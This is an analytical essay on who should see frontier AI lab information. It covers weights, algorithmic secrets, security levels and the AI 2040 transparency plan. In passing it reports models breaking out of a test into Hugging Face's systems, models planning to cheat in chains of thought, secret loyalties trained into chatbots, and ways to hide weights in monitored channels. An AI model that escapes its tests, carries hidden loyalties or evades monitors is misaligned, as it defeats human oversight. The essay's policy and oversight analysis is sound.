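# Tiered access to information about frontier AI research: who should see what

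## What a frontier AI company knows, and who asks to see it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do this work largely in private, and they know much that outsiders don't, including how they trained a model, what it did in tests and what went wrong when staff used it. Legislators, researchers and the public need some of this information to judge how dangerous the models are. Some of it would also help a thief copy a model, a rival catch up or an attacker get around a model's safeguards.

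Tiered access is one way of handling the conflict. A tiered scheme sorts information by the harm its spread could do, then gives each tier its own rules about who may see an item and who may move it to a wider audience. Three tiers cover most of what a company holds:

- Restricted model internals, which almost nobody may view directly: the model's weights and activations, and some of the data and settings behind its training.
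- Internal lab records, the working documents: code, experiment logs, model transcripts, risk assessments, incident reports and decision notes.
- Public disclosures, which anyone may read: system cards, safety frameworks, published evaluations and redacted reports.

The division resembles the three databases in the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a proposal for AI development under a US–China agreement, but companies and laws divide the information differently.

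AI companies disclose little to the public, and by one measure they are disclosing less than before. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual scoring of AI developers, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. They disclosed least about training data, the computing power used for training, and how people use the models after release and with what effects. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also describes lapses by individual companies. Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and Google published its documents on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers took up the matter. One developer, AI21 Labs, improved its ranking from second-to-last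 in 2023 to first in 2025.

### What a company holds

A language model is a large neural network, and training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Whoever has the weights can run a copy of the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, explains why they are such an attractive target. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and anyone trying to reproduce either model would also need the data and the know-how. A thief with the weight file needs only the computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and the model's architecture, the layout of the network, which the thief might infer from the file itself. The thief can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so a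 company can watch for transfers that large, but nobody can recall a copy once it is out. By RAND's count, copies of at least one of the most capable models of their time, and arguably two, had already got out by 2024.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes a particular input. Researchers study them to understand what happens inside a model, which makes them important for safety work. They can also contain traces of a user's text, and someone with enough of them could in principle solve for the weights of the layers that produced them. A heavily used model generates too many activations for copying them all to be practical, but a useful sample could be small enough to copy.

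Training data shows what a model could have learned, including personal details, copyrighted books or papers on dangerous pathogens. If the data spread, it could expose the people who appear in it and save a rival the work of collecting and cleaning it. The full set is large (RAND repeats a rumour of more than 10 terabytes for GPT-4). Much of it comes from the public web or commercial sellers, so the company never had exclusive control of that part. The list of sources and their proportions and the settings of the training run are far smaller, and either would be easy to copy.

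Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published two years after its work on weights, drew on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 specialists. It cites evidence that better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. A stolen method gives the thief an advantage in every model they build afterwards, provided they have the computers, data and engineers to apply it, but it does not give them a working model. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole that technique before its publication could have made every model they later built more usable.

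An algorithmic secret may also be small enough to pass on in conversation. Workshop participants said that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, on which current language models rest, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They worried more about people than about hacking. In October 2026 an OpenAI engineer faced a charge of hiding a recording device in a conference room, which officials described as an attempt to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). Algorithmic secrets are also hard to assign to a single tier, because the same training recipe can be in a code repository, a design document and the memory of the person who wrote it, and restricting access to one copy doesn't protect the others.

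Anyone who can read a company's code can learn its methods, and code is easy to copy. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed around 500,000 lines of source code for its coding tool, Claude Code. Days earlier, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*, the company had left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of an unreleased model. At 40 characters a line, the leaked code would be about 20 megabytes, roughly a hundred-thousandth the size of a two-terabyte weight file. Training code would be more valuable to a rival than this product code and is no harder to copy.

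Experiment logs record which ideas worked and which failed, and both are useful to a rival. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this figure left out the earlier research and trial experiments. A competitor with the logs could skip many of those trials.

A chain of thought is the text a model writes while reasoning, before its answer. It may show that the model planned to cheat on a task, or that it misread an instruction. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) warn in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that releasing chains of thought could make future models easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards. Rivals could also train their own models on chains of thought, which are plain text and can be copied in seconds.

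Evaluations test what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone break into a computer network or grow a pathogen. Both the headline result and the full record fit in an ordinary document. Outsiders can use the headline result to judge how worried to be. The full record is more sensitive because it may contain the prompts that worked and the gaps that testers found in the safeguards, and because a test loses its value once its questions and answers reach the web and end up in training data.

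Incident reports describe failures, such as a security breach or a model that acted outside its instructions. Risk assessments and decision notes show what managers knew about such dangers when they went ahead. These documents may be the most useful for judging whether a company deserves trust, and they contain little that would help anyone build a model. Disclosure mostly hurts the company, through lawsuits and lost reputation, though a report on an unrepaired flaw also helps attackers. For such material, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends giving the public high-level summaries and using secure channels to give regulators and trusted third parties details such as which employees can reach internal models.

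The remaining documents are published and meant to be copied. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its tests and known risks. A safety framework sets out what a company undertakes to do as its models become more capable. A competitor may infer a method from a published result, but outsiders more often complain about what these documents leave out.

### Information hazards and security levels

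The general term for these dangers, "information hazard," comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). It means a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The harm can come from specific data, such as the genome of a lethal virus or the weights of a model. It can also come from a bare idea, because a capable developer who learns that something is possible may work out how to do it. Even drawing attention to published facts can be harmful, because it saves an adversary the trouble of searching for them.

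Bostrom also separates information that strengthens an enemy from information that strengthens a competitor. The distinction matters for AI companies, which have both enemies and competitors. A company that withholds a training method may be protecting the public or its market share, and an outsider who cannot see the method can't easily tell which. Calling something an information hazard also doesn't settle whether to publish it, because Bostrom catalogues harms without weighing them against the benefits of knowledge. He notes that clumsy suppression can backfire, since an adversary who notices the concealment may conclude that the secret is valuable.

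RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, rate a company's defences by the strongest attacker they are likely to stop.

| Level | Attack that the defences can probably stop | Rough resources of such an attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic efforts by professionals | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but better access |
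| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most such operations. Companies do not publish their level. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4.

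RAND devised the levels for weights, which a company can keep on a few guarded servers. Applying them to algorithmic secrets costs much more, because those secrets are spread across people and their conversations. At the top level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list a ban on remote work, travel restrictions, living quarters on site, and a rule that nobody works across the most sensitive compartments. Intelligence specialists mostly thought the advanced physical measures were essential against states, while some specialists from conventional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. Compartments also make oversight harder, because they keep honest employees as well as spies from assembling the whole picture, and employees are often the first people in a position to notice that something is wrong.

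### Viewing, using and releasing

There are at least three kinds of access, though people who argue about it often treat it as a single permission. A person may be allowed to view an item, to use it without viewing it, or to decide that others may have it.

Anyone who types a question into a chatbot uses a model's weights without seeing them. RAND observed in 2024 that most work with weights inside a company doesn't require the freedom to read the whole file either, so staff can use interfaces that resist copying. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) treats letting people use information without seeing all of it as a general design problem. Its everyday example is a bomb-sniffing dog, which lets a guard learn that a bag is safe without learning what is in it. A regulator could likewise have a program count the serious incidents in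 a company's logs and receive only the total.

But the answer itself may reveal the input, as when a rival asks a model enough questions to train an imitation. The regulator also has to trust that the logs were complete and the program worked as claimed, which usually requires someone to look more closely. Cryptography can help, since some methods compute on data that stays encrypted throughout. When Trask and colleagues wrote, though, the more computationally demanding methods were slow even for simple tasks, and general-purpose software for them did not yet exist.

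Permission to release information is separate from permission to see it. An engineer may read training code but have no authority to publish any of it. An outside evaluator may have limited access to company records but the final say over a public report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the developer gets a limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions, while the evaluator keeps editorial control. If the contract instead gave the company a veto, the evaluator would have the same access, but the public might learn nothing.

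In practice, these permissions are hard to keep separate. Trask and colleagues call the main difficulty the copy problem: once someone has received information, only law or reputation, not any technical barrier, keeps them from passing it on. An owner who lets someone view information therefore risks its release, which gives companies a serious reason to refuse. Giving everything to a trusted inspector doesn't solve this, because the inspector then knows more than anyone else outside the company and also needs oversight.

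### Who asks, and for what decision

*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that a company should choose what to disclose by starting from the reader's decision. It borrows the test of materiality from financial reporting, under which information counts if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to change what its main readers decide. The result depends on the reader, so a model's benchmark scores may help a researcher or a customer but mean little to an investor, who would rather know where the risks concentrate and which executive is responsible for them. Both authors come from corporate sustainability reporting and have a stake in the matter. The article promotes draft disclosure recommendations published by Partnership on AI, which employs Wallace and is a client of Allison-Hope.

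Their examples are investors, governments, civil society groups and AI researchers. The same reasoning extends to everyone who asks a frontier company for information.

| Audience | Decision it faces | Information that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Whether to raise an alarm or change a design | Logs, transcripts and test results from their own and neighbouring projects |
| Boards and investors | Whether to approve a release; where to put money | Main risks, strategy, who is accountable |
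| Auditors | Whether the company's safety claims hold up | The records behind the claims, and use of the model itself |
| Regulators | Whether the company broke a rule, and whether the rule is any good | Risk assessments, incident reports, accounts of models in internal use |
| Security agencies | How to prepare for new attacks and prevent theft | Tests of dangerous capabilities, reports of breaches |
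| Rival companies | Whether their own models share a flaw | Incident and misuse reports, safety methods |
| Foreign governments | Whether to trust an agreement or impose limits of their own | Evidence of what the company is training and with how much computing power |
| Outside researchers | Which risks to study and which safeguards to test | Training methods, failures, access to models |
| The public and civil society | Whether to use a product; what to demand of legislators | Harms to people, in plain language |

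Very few of these decisions require anyone to view weights. Several require internal lab records, the documents over which companies have the most discretion. Companies can phrase their commitments loosely; for example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that lists model information, evaluation results and mitigation plans as things the company "may" share with governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk. The reviewers gave the passage 50% and asked for more precision.

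Rivals and foreign governments are difficult cases because they are both legitimate readers and likely thieves. Anthropic published its September 2026 report on misuse of its models, which Allison-Hope and Wallace discuss, partly so that other developers could spot similar threats. The report covered, among other things, a surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. A competitor can act on a warning like that without learning how Anthropic trains its models.

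### How much outsiders miss

Nobody has properly measured how much an outsider loses by relying on public information and gossip, but Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made a guess in the spring of 2026. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* compares the private information that comes with a job at a frontier company with knowing today everything, including rumours, that he would otherwise know some number of months from now. He estimated that 2.5 months of this foresight would be as useful as the private information for making AI go well, which was close to the median view of the company employees he had asked.

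He reached the figure by considering three kinds of inside knowledge. He thinks the most valuable is knowledge of safety work: how companies train a model's character, what problems come up and how staff respond. Early knowledge of new models comes second. It used to be worth more, when OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before release and kept its first reasoning model, o1, quiet for about ten months. By 2026, competition had pushed companies to release sooner. He ranks knowledge of algorithms last, because most of what researchers know about the risk of misaligned AI does not depend on algorithmic details.

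That ranking contrasts with RAND's. If Buck is right, outside safety researchers can most easily do without the methods whose theft would matter most to a competitor, and they have more use for the details of safety training, which are probably worth less to a thief. One reader of the forum copy asked why companies guarded those details at all.

The number deserves little weight. It is one person's estimate, and he talks to company staff all the time, so the gap would be wider for a less connected academic or a legislator. An employee also learns mainly about one company, and knows only part of what its chief executive knows. Other readers objected that reading results teaches less than running one's own experiments, and that companies seem to have kept many trade secrets from outside researchers. They also disputed his evidence that companies have few secrets, which is that models with freely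 downloadable weights are not far behind. Developers may have trained those models on the outputs of the leading ones, which would make the developers' own methods look better than they are. Finally, the crystal ball measures usefulness to a researcher, but a regulator who must prove that a company broke a rule cannot wait 2.5 months for rumours, and may never get the necessary document from them.

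Buck expects the gap to shrink in the near term and then perhaps grow sharply. If a company used AI to speed up its research and pulled clearly ahead, it would face less pressure to release its best models and could keep them for internal use. Two months would also bring far more progress than they do now.

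## AI 2040's plan to publish almost all AI research

AI companies today publish only a small part of their research, and they choose which part. *AI 2040*, released by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends making almost all frontier AI research public as it happens and keeping only the models themselves and a few other items secret. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence (AI that is better than the best humans at everything) ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* describes, year by year, a future the nonprofit recommends rather than one it predicts, in which the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

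AI 2040 calls its policy total research transparency. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its six authors and a former OpenAI researcher, described it to Axios' *First look* (2026) as openness about "everything but the model weights", so that outside groups could "check the AI company's homework". Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in their write-up of an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, list it as one of four principles behind the US–China deal. The others are to buy time, to spread AI across many companies and countries, and to keep progress reversible, so that if the deal collapsed the two sides would destroy the datacentres they had built under it. There would be no global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies and could see what the other country's companies were doing.

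### Three requirements

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* starts with three requirements: verification must not depend on trust, even states must be unable to steal model weights, and the public must still be able to use frontier models.

Verification without trust means that each government can confirm that the other is keeping to the deal even if it expects cheating. To do this, each must know how the other is using its computing power. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the scenario's team thinks the two countries could track down about 98.5% of existing AI chips. Most are in enormous buildings that are hard to hide, and sales records lead to many of the rest. The chips would then move to sites that both countries inspect. A covert project could still run on the missing 1.5%.

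A leak of the weights would speed up any covert project and make misuse easier. AI 2040 doesn't regard either outcome as necessarily fatal, but it says strong protection will probably become essential once models match top human experts. It also calls direct use of the models perhaps the most important form of transparency, because people learn much more from trying a model than from reading an evaluation report.

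Two less open designs would also meet these requirements. Filtered transparency lets redacted reports out of a guarded site, while algorithmic security also keeps the researchers inside. AI 2040 favors openness because it considers bad regulation a greater concern than covert projects.

### Two kinds of datacentre and three databases

The design separates the datacentres where companies build models from those where they run them. An inference datacentre runs finished models for customers, including chatbots, most AI agents and the models that control robots. It may accept any request, but may release only verified outputs from approved models. A research datacentre is for training and experiments. It is much more dangerous, because a company could use it to automate AI research and set off an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds the next one faster. Several technology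 companies would own and run their own facilities on each research campus. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that engineers could limit the speed of the connections between chips in inference datacentres, which would make training there extremely inefficient.

Records from the research datacentres go into three databases. The opaque internal database holds the restricted model internals, including some training data and settings. No human may view it directly, not even the company's own researchers. The transparent internal database holds everything else, including all code, prompts and the models' chains of thought. Only people physically inside the campus can read it directly. The transparent public database is open to anyone with an internet connection. It records everything that enters or leaves the campus, what researchers do on the clusters, and what members of the public ask for.

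Anyone may request an item from the transparent internal database, and the company cannot veto the request. A journalist could ask for a particular file, or have an AI search the records and write a short report on the state of a line of research. The main restriction is a cap of about 1 megabyte per second on all outgoing data. Users bid for this capacity in a continuous auction, and a copy of whatever they take out goes into the public database, where everyone else can get it for free. AI 2040 expects nearly all algorithms to become public immediately.

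An auction favours people with money. A company with something to hide could buy capacity just to keep others from using it, and a university that paid to extract an awkward record would bear the whole cost, though everyone could then read it. Most of the raw record would also stay inside the campus. If a million AI agents each wrote 50 tokens a second, or about 200 bytes, they would together produce 200 megabytes a second, which is 200 times the cap. The public would have to rely heavily on summaries written by an AI inside the campus, and would need some reason to trust that AI.

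US and Chinese auditors would use monitoring devices to make sure that each company's machines logged their activity and that the logs reached the right database. Kokotajlo suggested to Lawfare that countries such as Singapore and Switzerland might send auditors too. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready.

One proposed device is a gateway on the connection between a datacentre and the outside world. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), the gateway timestamps all the traffic and computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of it. If inspectors later ask, the company has to show that the work it declared matches the fingerprints. To keep the cost down, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that the company commit to its records in advance and that inspectors check a random few on computers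 with no outside connection. nacicankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, puts the gateway's upfront cost at under 0.01% of the datacentre's, although taps on the much heavier traffic between machines inside would be harder to introduce. Rodriguez and Cox put the cost of the verification hardware as a whole at perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new datacentre.

Under this scheme, whoever makes a request decides what becomes public, not the company. But someone still has to decide which datasets and settings belong in the opaque database, and a company would have a strong incentive to describe its best training recipe as a sensitive setting. Auditors could catch that only if they understood the company's research nearly as well as its staff did.

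### What the bandwidth cap protects

The cap works because weights are very large and ideas are small. The sizes below are illustrative.

| Item | Size | Time to leave at 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|
| Written description of an algorithm | 100 kilobytes | 0.1 seconds |
| Source code the size of the Claude Code leak | 20 megabytes | 20 seconds |
| Model weights, using the whole channel | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days |
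| Model weights, hidden in a thousandth of the traffic | 1 terabyte | About 32 years |

At 1 megabyte per second, sending a terabyte takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Alexander writes that stealing the weights over the network would take decades. If the thief controlled the whole channel, that would be true only if the weights were hundreds of times larger, since about 630 terabytes could be sent in 20 years at this rate. It could also be true of a 1-terabyte model if the thief controlled only a tiny fraction of the traffic, as in the last row.

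An open theft would be hard to carry out even in 11.6 days. The thief would have to keep winning the auction throughout, and a copy of everything they took would appear in a public database as they took it. A careful thief would therefore disguise the weights as something else, such as experimental results, and send them out slowly. In the forum discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader pointed out that the plan concedes in a footnote that a cheat could hide work in the monitored channels. *AI 2040* sets a numerical target for verifying computing power (99.99% confidence that 99.9% of it has been checked), and the reader asked for a similar bound on hidden messages. Without one, nobody can say whether a theft would realistically take closer to 12 days or 32 years. A thief could also save time by compressing the file.

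The cap covers only one of the ways data could leave. Finished models have to be sent from the research datacentres to the inference datacentres, and that link must be fast because the weights are so large. The inference datacentres hold their own copies while sending answers to the whole world, so their security depends on checking that each output came from an approved model. People could also carry data out, since a terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, so guards would check anyone leaving to see if they had storage devices.

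A search wouldn't find an algorithm that someone had memorised, and algorithms are too small for the cap to slow down. AI 2040 accepts this, and its main defence against leaks of new algorithms is to have fewer of them, by steering companies towards progress through more computing power. But other dangerous information is just as compact. A method for making a pathogen more transmissible could leave in a tenth of a second, and everyone could then read it in the public database. For information like that, the safeguard has to be either putting it in the opaque database or having the model refuse to produce it.

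### Experiments by outsiders and private use by customers

Anyone could buy computing time in a research datacentre and have the same access as the company's own researchers, who could run experiments on the models but not view their weights. Suppose an academic suspects that one stage of training makes a model more deceptive. They could write a program that loads a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training), trains it further on examples of their choosing, and tests it for deception before and after. The program would run inside the campus, where the weights are kept. The academic would receive the scores, some transcripts and perhaps a graph of the model's errors falling during training. These results would pass through the public database, so everyone else could see them too.

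This arrangement applies the distinction between using and viewing to a whole industry, and here too results can reveal inputs. An outsider's program could output pieces of the weights disguised as results, so the arrangement depends on the cap and on someone checking the programs. Outsiders could also train a copy of the model to drop its safeguards, which is a legitimate safety experiment but also the first step in misusing a model.

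Ordinary customers come under different rules, which depend on how dangerous their use is. The extreme-risk class covers AI that does AI research. It needs direct access to the research computers, so it runs in the research datacentres under strict controls. The high-risk class covers work such as building robots or chip factories, and research relevant to engineered pandemics. It runs in the inference datacentres, which must log what the models do. Everything else is lower-risk, including most chatbots and most use in medicine and law. For lower-risk uses, a provider may offer zero data retention, keeping no record of the conversation. The model can still refuse requests, and automatic filters still look for misuse.

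Kokotajlo told Lawfare that customers' conversations would stay private and face no more surveillance than they do today. That assurance is weaker for people who use the newest models, because the plan allows true zero data retention only for models behind the frontier. Guards would also carry all the high-risk logs, and some of the lower-risk ones, to the research datacentres for safety researchers to study. There, the logs would be next to a database from which anyone can request records. Customer data is supposed to be off limits to both researchers and the public, so the operators would have to remove personal details first, or let researchers study the logs only through programs. It is difficult to reliably remove personal details from a long conversation about someone's illness or lawsuit.

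### The arguments for openness

AI 2040 argues mainly that openness would produce better rules. Regulators need expert advice to decide which capabilities are too dangerous and which new methods to allow. At present, the experts with up-to-date information work for the companies being regulated, so they have a conflict of interest. If the evidence were public, academics, nonprofits and rival companies could publish their own analyses, and people would be more likely to catch mistakes.

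The conflict of interest and the shortage of information are both real. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Kokotajlo complained that OpenAI was releasing the details a few at a time. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote *total research transparency would be nice* in Planned Obsolescence just after spending months negotiating redactions with four companies. She argues that outsiders currently have to explain in advance why each piece of information matters, which prevents them from discovering risks they hadn't thought of.

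It is less certain that better evidence would lead to better decisions. In *AI 2040*, researchers find a promising route to continual learning, which would let a model learn on the job from small amounts of data. Companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice the discovery and debate it in public. It is extremely valuable commercially, but it could undermine safety cases, which rely on studying a model before its release, because a model that kept learning could acquire abilities that nobody had tested. This is a best case for the process, since there is only one important discovery and everyone is paying attention to it.

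A reader of the AI Futures Project's post imagined a more ordinary case, in which an Indian company describes a dataset that makes its model more pleasant to use, and academics begin to suspect that it also makes the model smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and is busy with complaints about bias, persuasion and an ocean datacentre that harms fish. By the time it raises the issue, competitors have copied the technique. The reader doubted that regulation of this kind could slow progress by more than a factor of two. Publishing code and logs would remove the part of the delay caused by the company's vague paper, but the regulator would still have too much to do.

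A second argument is that openness would speed up progress on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, by letting more people do useful research on it. Most people with the right skills work outside the leading companies and lack the latest models and evidence. This seems right, and access to experiments may matter more than access to documents. But people who want to make AI more capable would get the same access. Another forum reader noted that OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on the transformer, which Google had published, and argued that free sharing has driven most progress in the field. If so, openness would also speed up the research that the deal is meant to slow, and the regulators would have to hold that research back.

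AI 2040 argues that openness would itself weaken the incentive to race. Its reasoning is that a company's main advantage is its secret algorithms, so if rivals could copy every discovery at once, no company would gain much by hurrying to make one. Its example is "neuralese", reasoning in a model's internal numbers instead of readable words. Many researchers think that losing readable chains of thought would be bad for safety, yet each company has a reason to explore neuralese in case a competitor gets there first. With total transparency, each company could see that the others weren't pursuing neuralese, and going first would bring no advantage.

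This is probably the weakest of the arguments. A company that makes a discovery still has a head start in using it, and researchers often work hard for credit when they can't keep their results secret, as in universities. According to one participant in the forum discussion, one of the scenario's authors has conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation, not openness. Companies might also shift their effort to methods that only they could use because of their data or hardware. The plan partly encourages this, since under it regulators would favour advances that don't spread easily, such as methods that need vast computing power. Those advances would help covert projects less, but they would leave the leading companies with an advantage worth racing for. In reply to the general worry about lost investment, Kokotajlo says he would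 welcome less investment in algorithms.

Openness would also make agreements easier to check. To hide a forbidden training run, a company would have to predict every analysis that anyone in the world might perform on the logs, rather than fool a few busy auditors as it would under a closed system. Cotra adds that rules could be worded more loosely. For example, many companies say they intend not to put too much training pressure on their models' chains of thought, which is too vague for a formal audit. If outsiders could watch the training, they could object as soon as a company broke the spirit of the promise, and researchers at competing companies would have the expertise and motive to do so.

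This argument is persuasive for declared datacentres if their logs are complete. Public scrutiny can't detect an event that no machine recorded, so the US and Chinese monitors remain essential. Scrutiny also doesn't help with chips that a government has hidden.

The last major argument is about hidden loyalties. A company can train a model to favour certain people or causes and conceal it by not showing part of the training. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare the example of a chatbot with 100 million American users that quietly promotes the company leadership's favourite election candidate. If monitors recorded and published every step of training, others could look for such training in the record. AI 2040 concludes that total transparency "basically kills this threat" unless the US and China colluded.

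That claim is too strong, because the opaque database contains some of the training data. A few thousand examples that teach a secret loyalty would be easiest to hide in that data, which no human may view. An AI could search it and report back, but people would first need to know that the searching AI had no secret loyalty. Total transparency would make a secret loyalty much riskier to plant and would let outsiders test the model directly for signs of one.

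*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* makes a similar case for openness as a check on governments. Krier, a policy writer, had objected that under the plan an elite would decide which research to permit. According to the response, American and Chinese regulators would indeed ban the most dangerous directions, but on evidence that everyone could see. The public could then notice if a regulator punished one company and spared another for the same conduct. Noticing an unfair decision would not by itself let the public reverse it, but courts and legislatures would at least have the facts.

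Publishing almost all AI research fits poorly with AI 2040's principle that progress should be reversible. If the deal broke down, the two governments could destroy the new datacentres, but they couldn't make anyone forget a published algorithm. One forum reader thought governments should prefer policies they can later undo, because the arguments are so uncertain. Another warned that people might use newly published techniques to improve models whose weights are already freely available, which no datacentre inspection would prevent.

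### Safety theater and political opposition

AI 2040 raises one serious objection to its own plan. Some safety research makes a company look bad, especially tests that catch its models misbehaving. If the company had to publish every result, it might stop running such tests, or run only the ones it expected to pass. AI 2040 calls this "safety theater". Under filtered transparency, bad results would go to a smaller circle of auditors and other companies, so an honest test would hurt the company less.

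Outsiders, including the company's critics, could fill part of the gap by buying computing time and running the embarrassing tests that the company avoids. But staff often know where to look because they remember an odd result from months earlier, and outsiders would have to pay for tests that the company now funds. Staff might also become careful about what they put in writing. The databases capture what happens on the research computers, so they would miss a conversation in which a manager tells a colleague not to look into something. An argument over whether to release a model could also easily move to a phone call.

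The political obstacles are even larger. AI 2040 predicts opposition from the leading AI companies, which would lose their advantage over competitors, and from much of the US executive branch, because governments rarely give useful information to geopolitical rivals. Cotra, who supports the idea, says it would mean forcing some of the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable intellectual property, and the US to give up a large part of its lead over China. Alexander thinks China would have reason to accept, since it is behind and the deal would enforce a tie. One forum reader objected that a deal might make ordinary Chinese citizens richer but still reduce the power of the leaders who had to sign it. An AI 2040 author replied that those leaders would be in more danger if they lost the race.

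Axios lists other difficulties, including a gridlocked Congress and a Trump administration that had only recently come round to the idea of AI safety. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo has since said that the scenario should have included more domestic regulation before the deal with China, because a country that has already adopted a good version of the rules is more likely to persuade another to match them.

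Cotra thinks governments will probably have to settle for a narrower and less flexible system of outside auditing, which she works on at METR. She thinks such a system could achieve a lot, but that it would be harder to know whether powerful AI systems deserve trust without total research transparency.

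## AI 2040's closed alternatives, and the dispute over leaks

AI 2040 compares total research transparency with three policies that would make much less research public. Two of them, filtered transparency and algorithmic security, would let research continue behind a security boundary, a physical and digital line that protected information may cross only after a check. The third would ban large-scale AI research.

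### Filtered transparency

Under filtered transparency, AI researchers and American and Chinese auditors work inside the boundary, next to the computers. The auditors see enough to check that each side is keeping to the deal and to judge whether the models are safe. Any information may come in, but only three things may go out: finished model weights, which go to the inference datacentres; the auditors' reports, once both sides have approved a redacted version; and the researchers, who go home from time to time.

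Suppose a company invents an architecture that makes its models more capable but harder to monitor. The auditors could read the code and watch the tests. In their public report, they might disclose that the company had changed its architecture and that they considered the risk acceptable, without describing the change. An academic could read the report and try the finished model, but couldn't check whether the auditors had run the right tests.

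Outsiders therefore have to trust the auditors to be competent, independent and not too busy. AI 2040 gives the example of several American companies that share a political bias and train it into their models. The American auditors might miss it, or might notice and not mind because their government shares the bias. The Chinese auditors might not care. Outsiders also have to trust whoever does the redacting. Since both sides must approve a report, either could probably hold up a passage that embarrassed it.

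How much the public learns under filtered transparency depends almost entirely on how much is redacted. The design can range from close to publishing everything, with very few redactions, to close to algorithmic security, with very many. Two governments could therefore agree to the same design and expect completely different reports.

A government could also show the evidence to academics and rival companies without publishing it. Rivals would understand it and would be glad to report a competitor's recklessness. But the government would choose the experts, and AI 2040 points out that every company would still be biased against rules for the whole industry. Companies would also keep some of their reasons to race. If one had started work on neuralese (unreadable reasoning), it would want to persuade the auditors that the method was safer than it sounded, because it might become the company's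 main advantage.

### Algorithmic security

Algorithmic security goes further and tries to keep new methods from getting out at all. Researchers can memorise most methods, so they can't go home and must live on site with the auditors. None of them may send information out, not even the auditors' reports, because someone could use a permitted channel to smuggle out hidden data. Finished models still go to the inference datacentres, so the public could use a new model without knowing anything about how the company made it.

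The two governments would have to trust their auditors almost completely. AI 2040 compares this to "handing off trust", because so little information gets out that nobody outside can oversee the work. If an auditor made a serious mistake, or came to sympathise with the researchers they had lived with for a year, their own government might never find out. Confinement would also have to last until the methods people knew were out of date, which could take years. That would deter many good researchers, and probably many good auditors.

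Even then, AI 2040 says only that the design would "maybe" protect algorithms at SL5, the security level meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

### A ban on large-scale research

The last option, which AI 2040 calls "Shut it all down", bans AI research that needs a lot of computing power. Governments would declare their chips and inspectors would visit the sites, but nobody would need digital access to anyone's research. There would be no new algorithms to leak from large projects and no new safety cases to review. Outsiders would mainly have to trust the inspectors to find hidden chips.

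In the scenario, such a ban lasts about six months in 2029. A long-term ban belongs to a separate strategy, Plan S, and resembles a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting the development of superintelligence. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi quotes MIRI's Nate Soares as calling AI 2040 the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. But Soares doubts that the main plan would work as written. He expects that people using AI to work on alignment would settle on wrong answers and press on, although the attempt might produce evidence that convinced leaders to shut research down.

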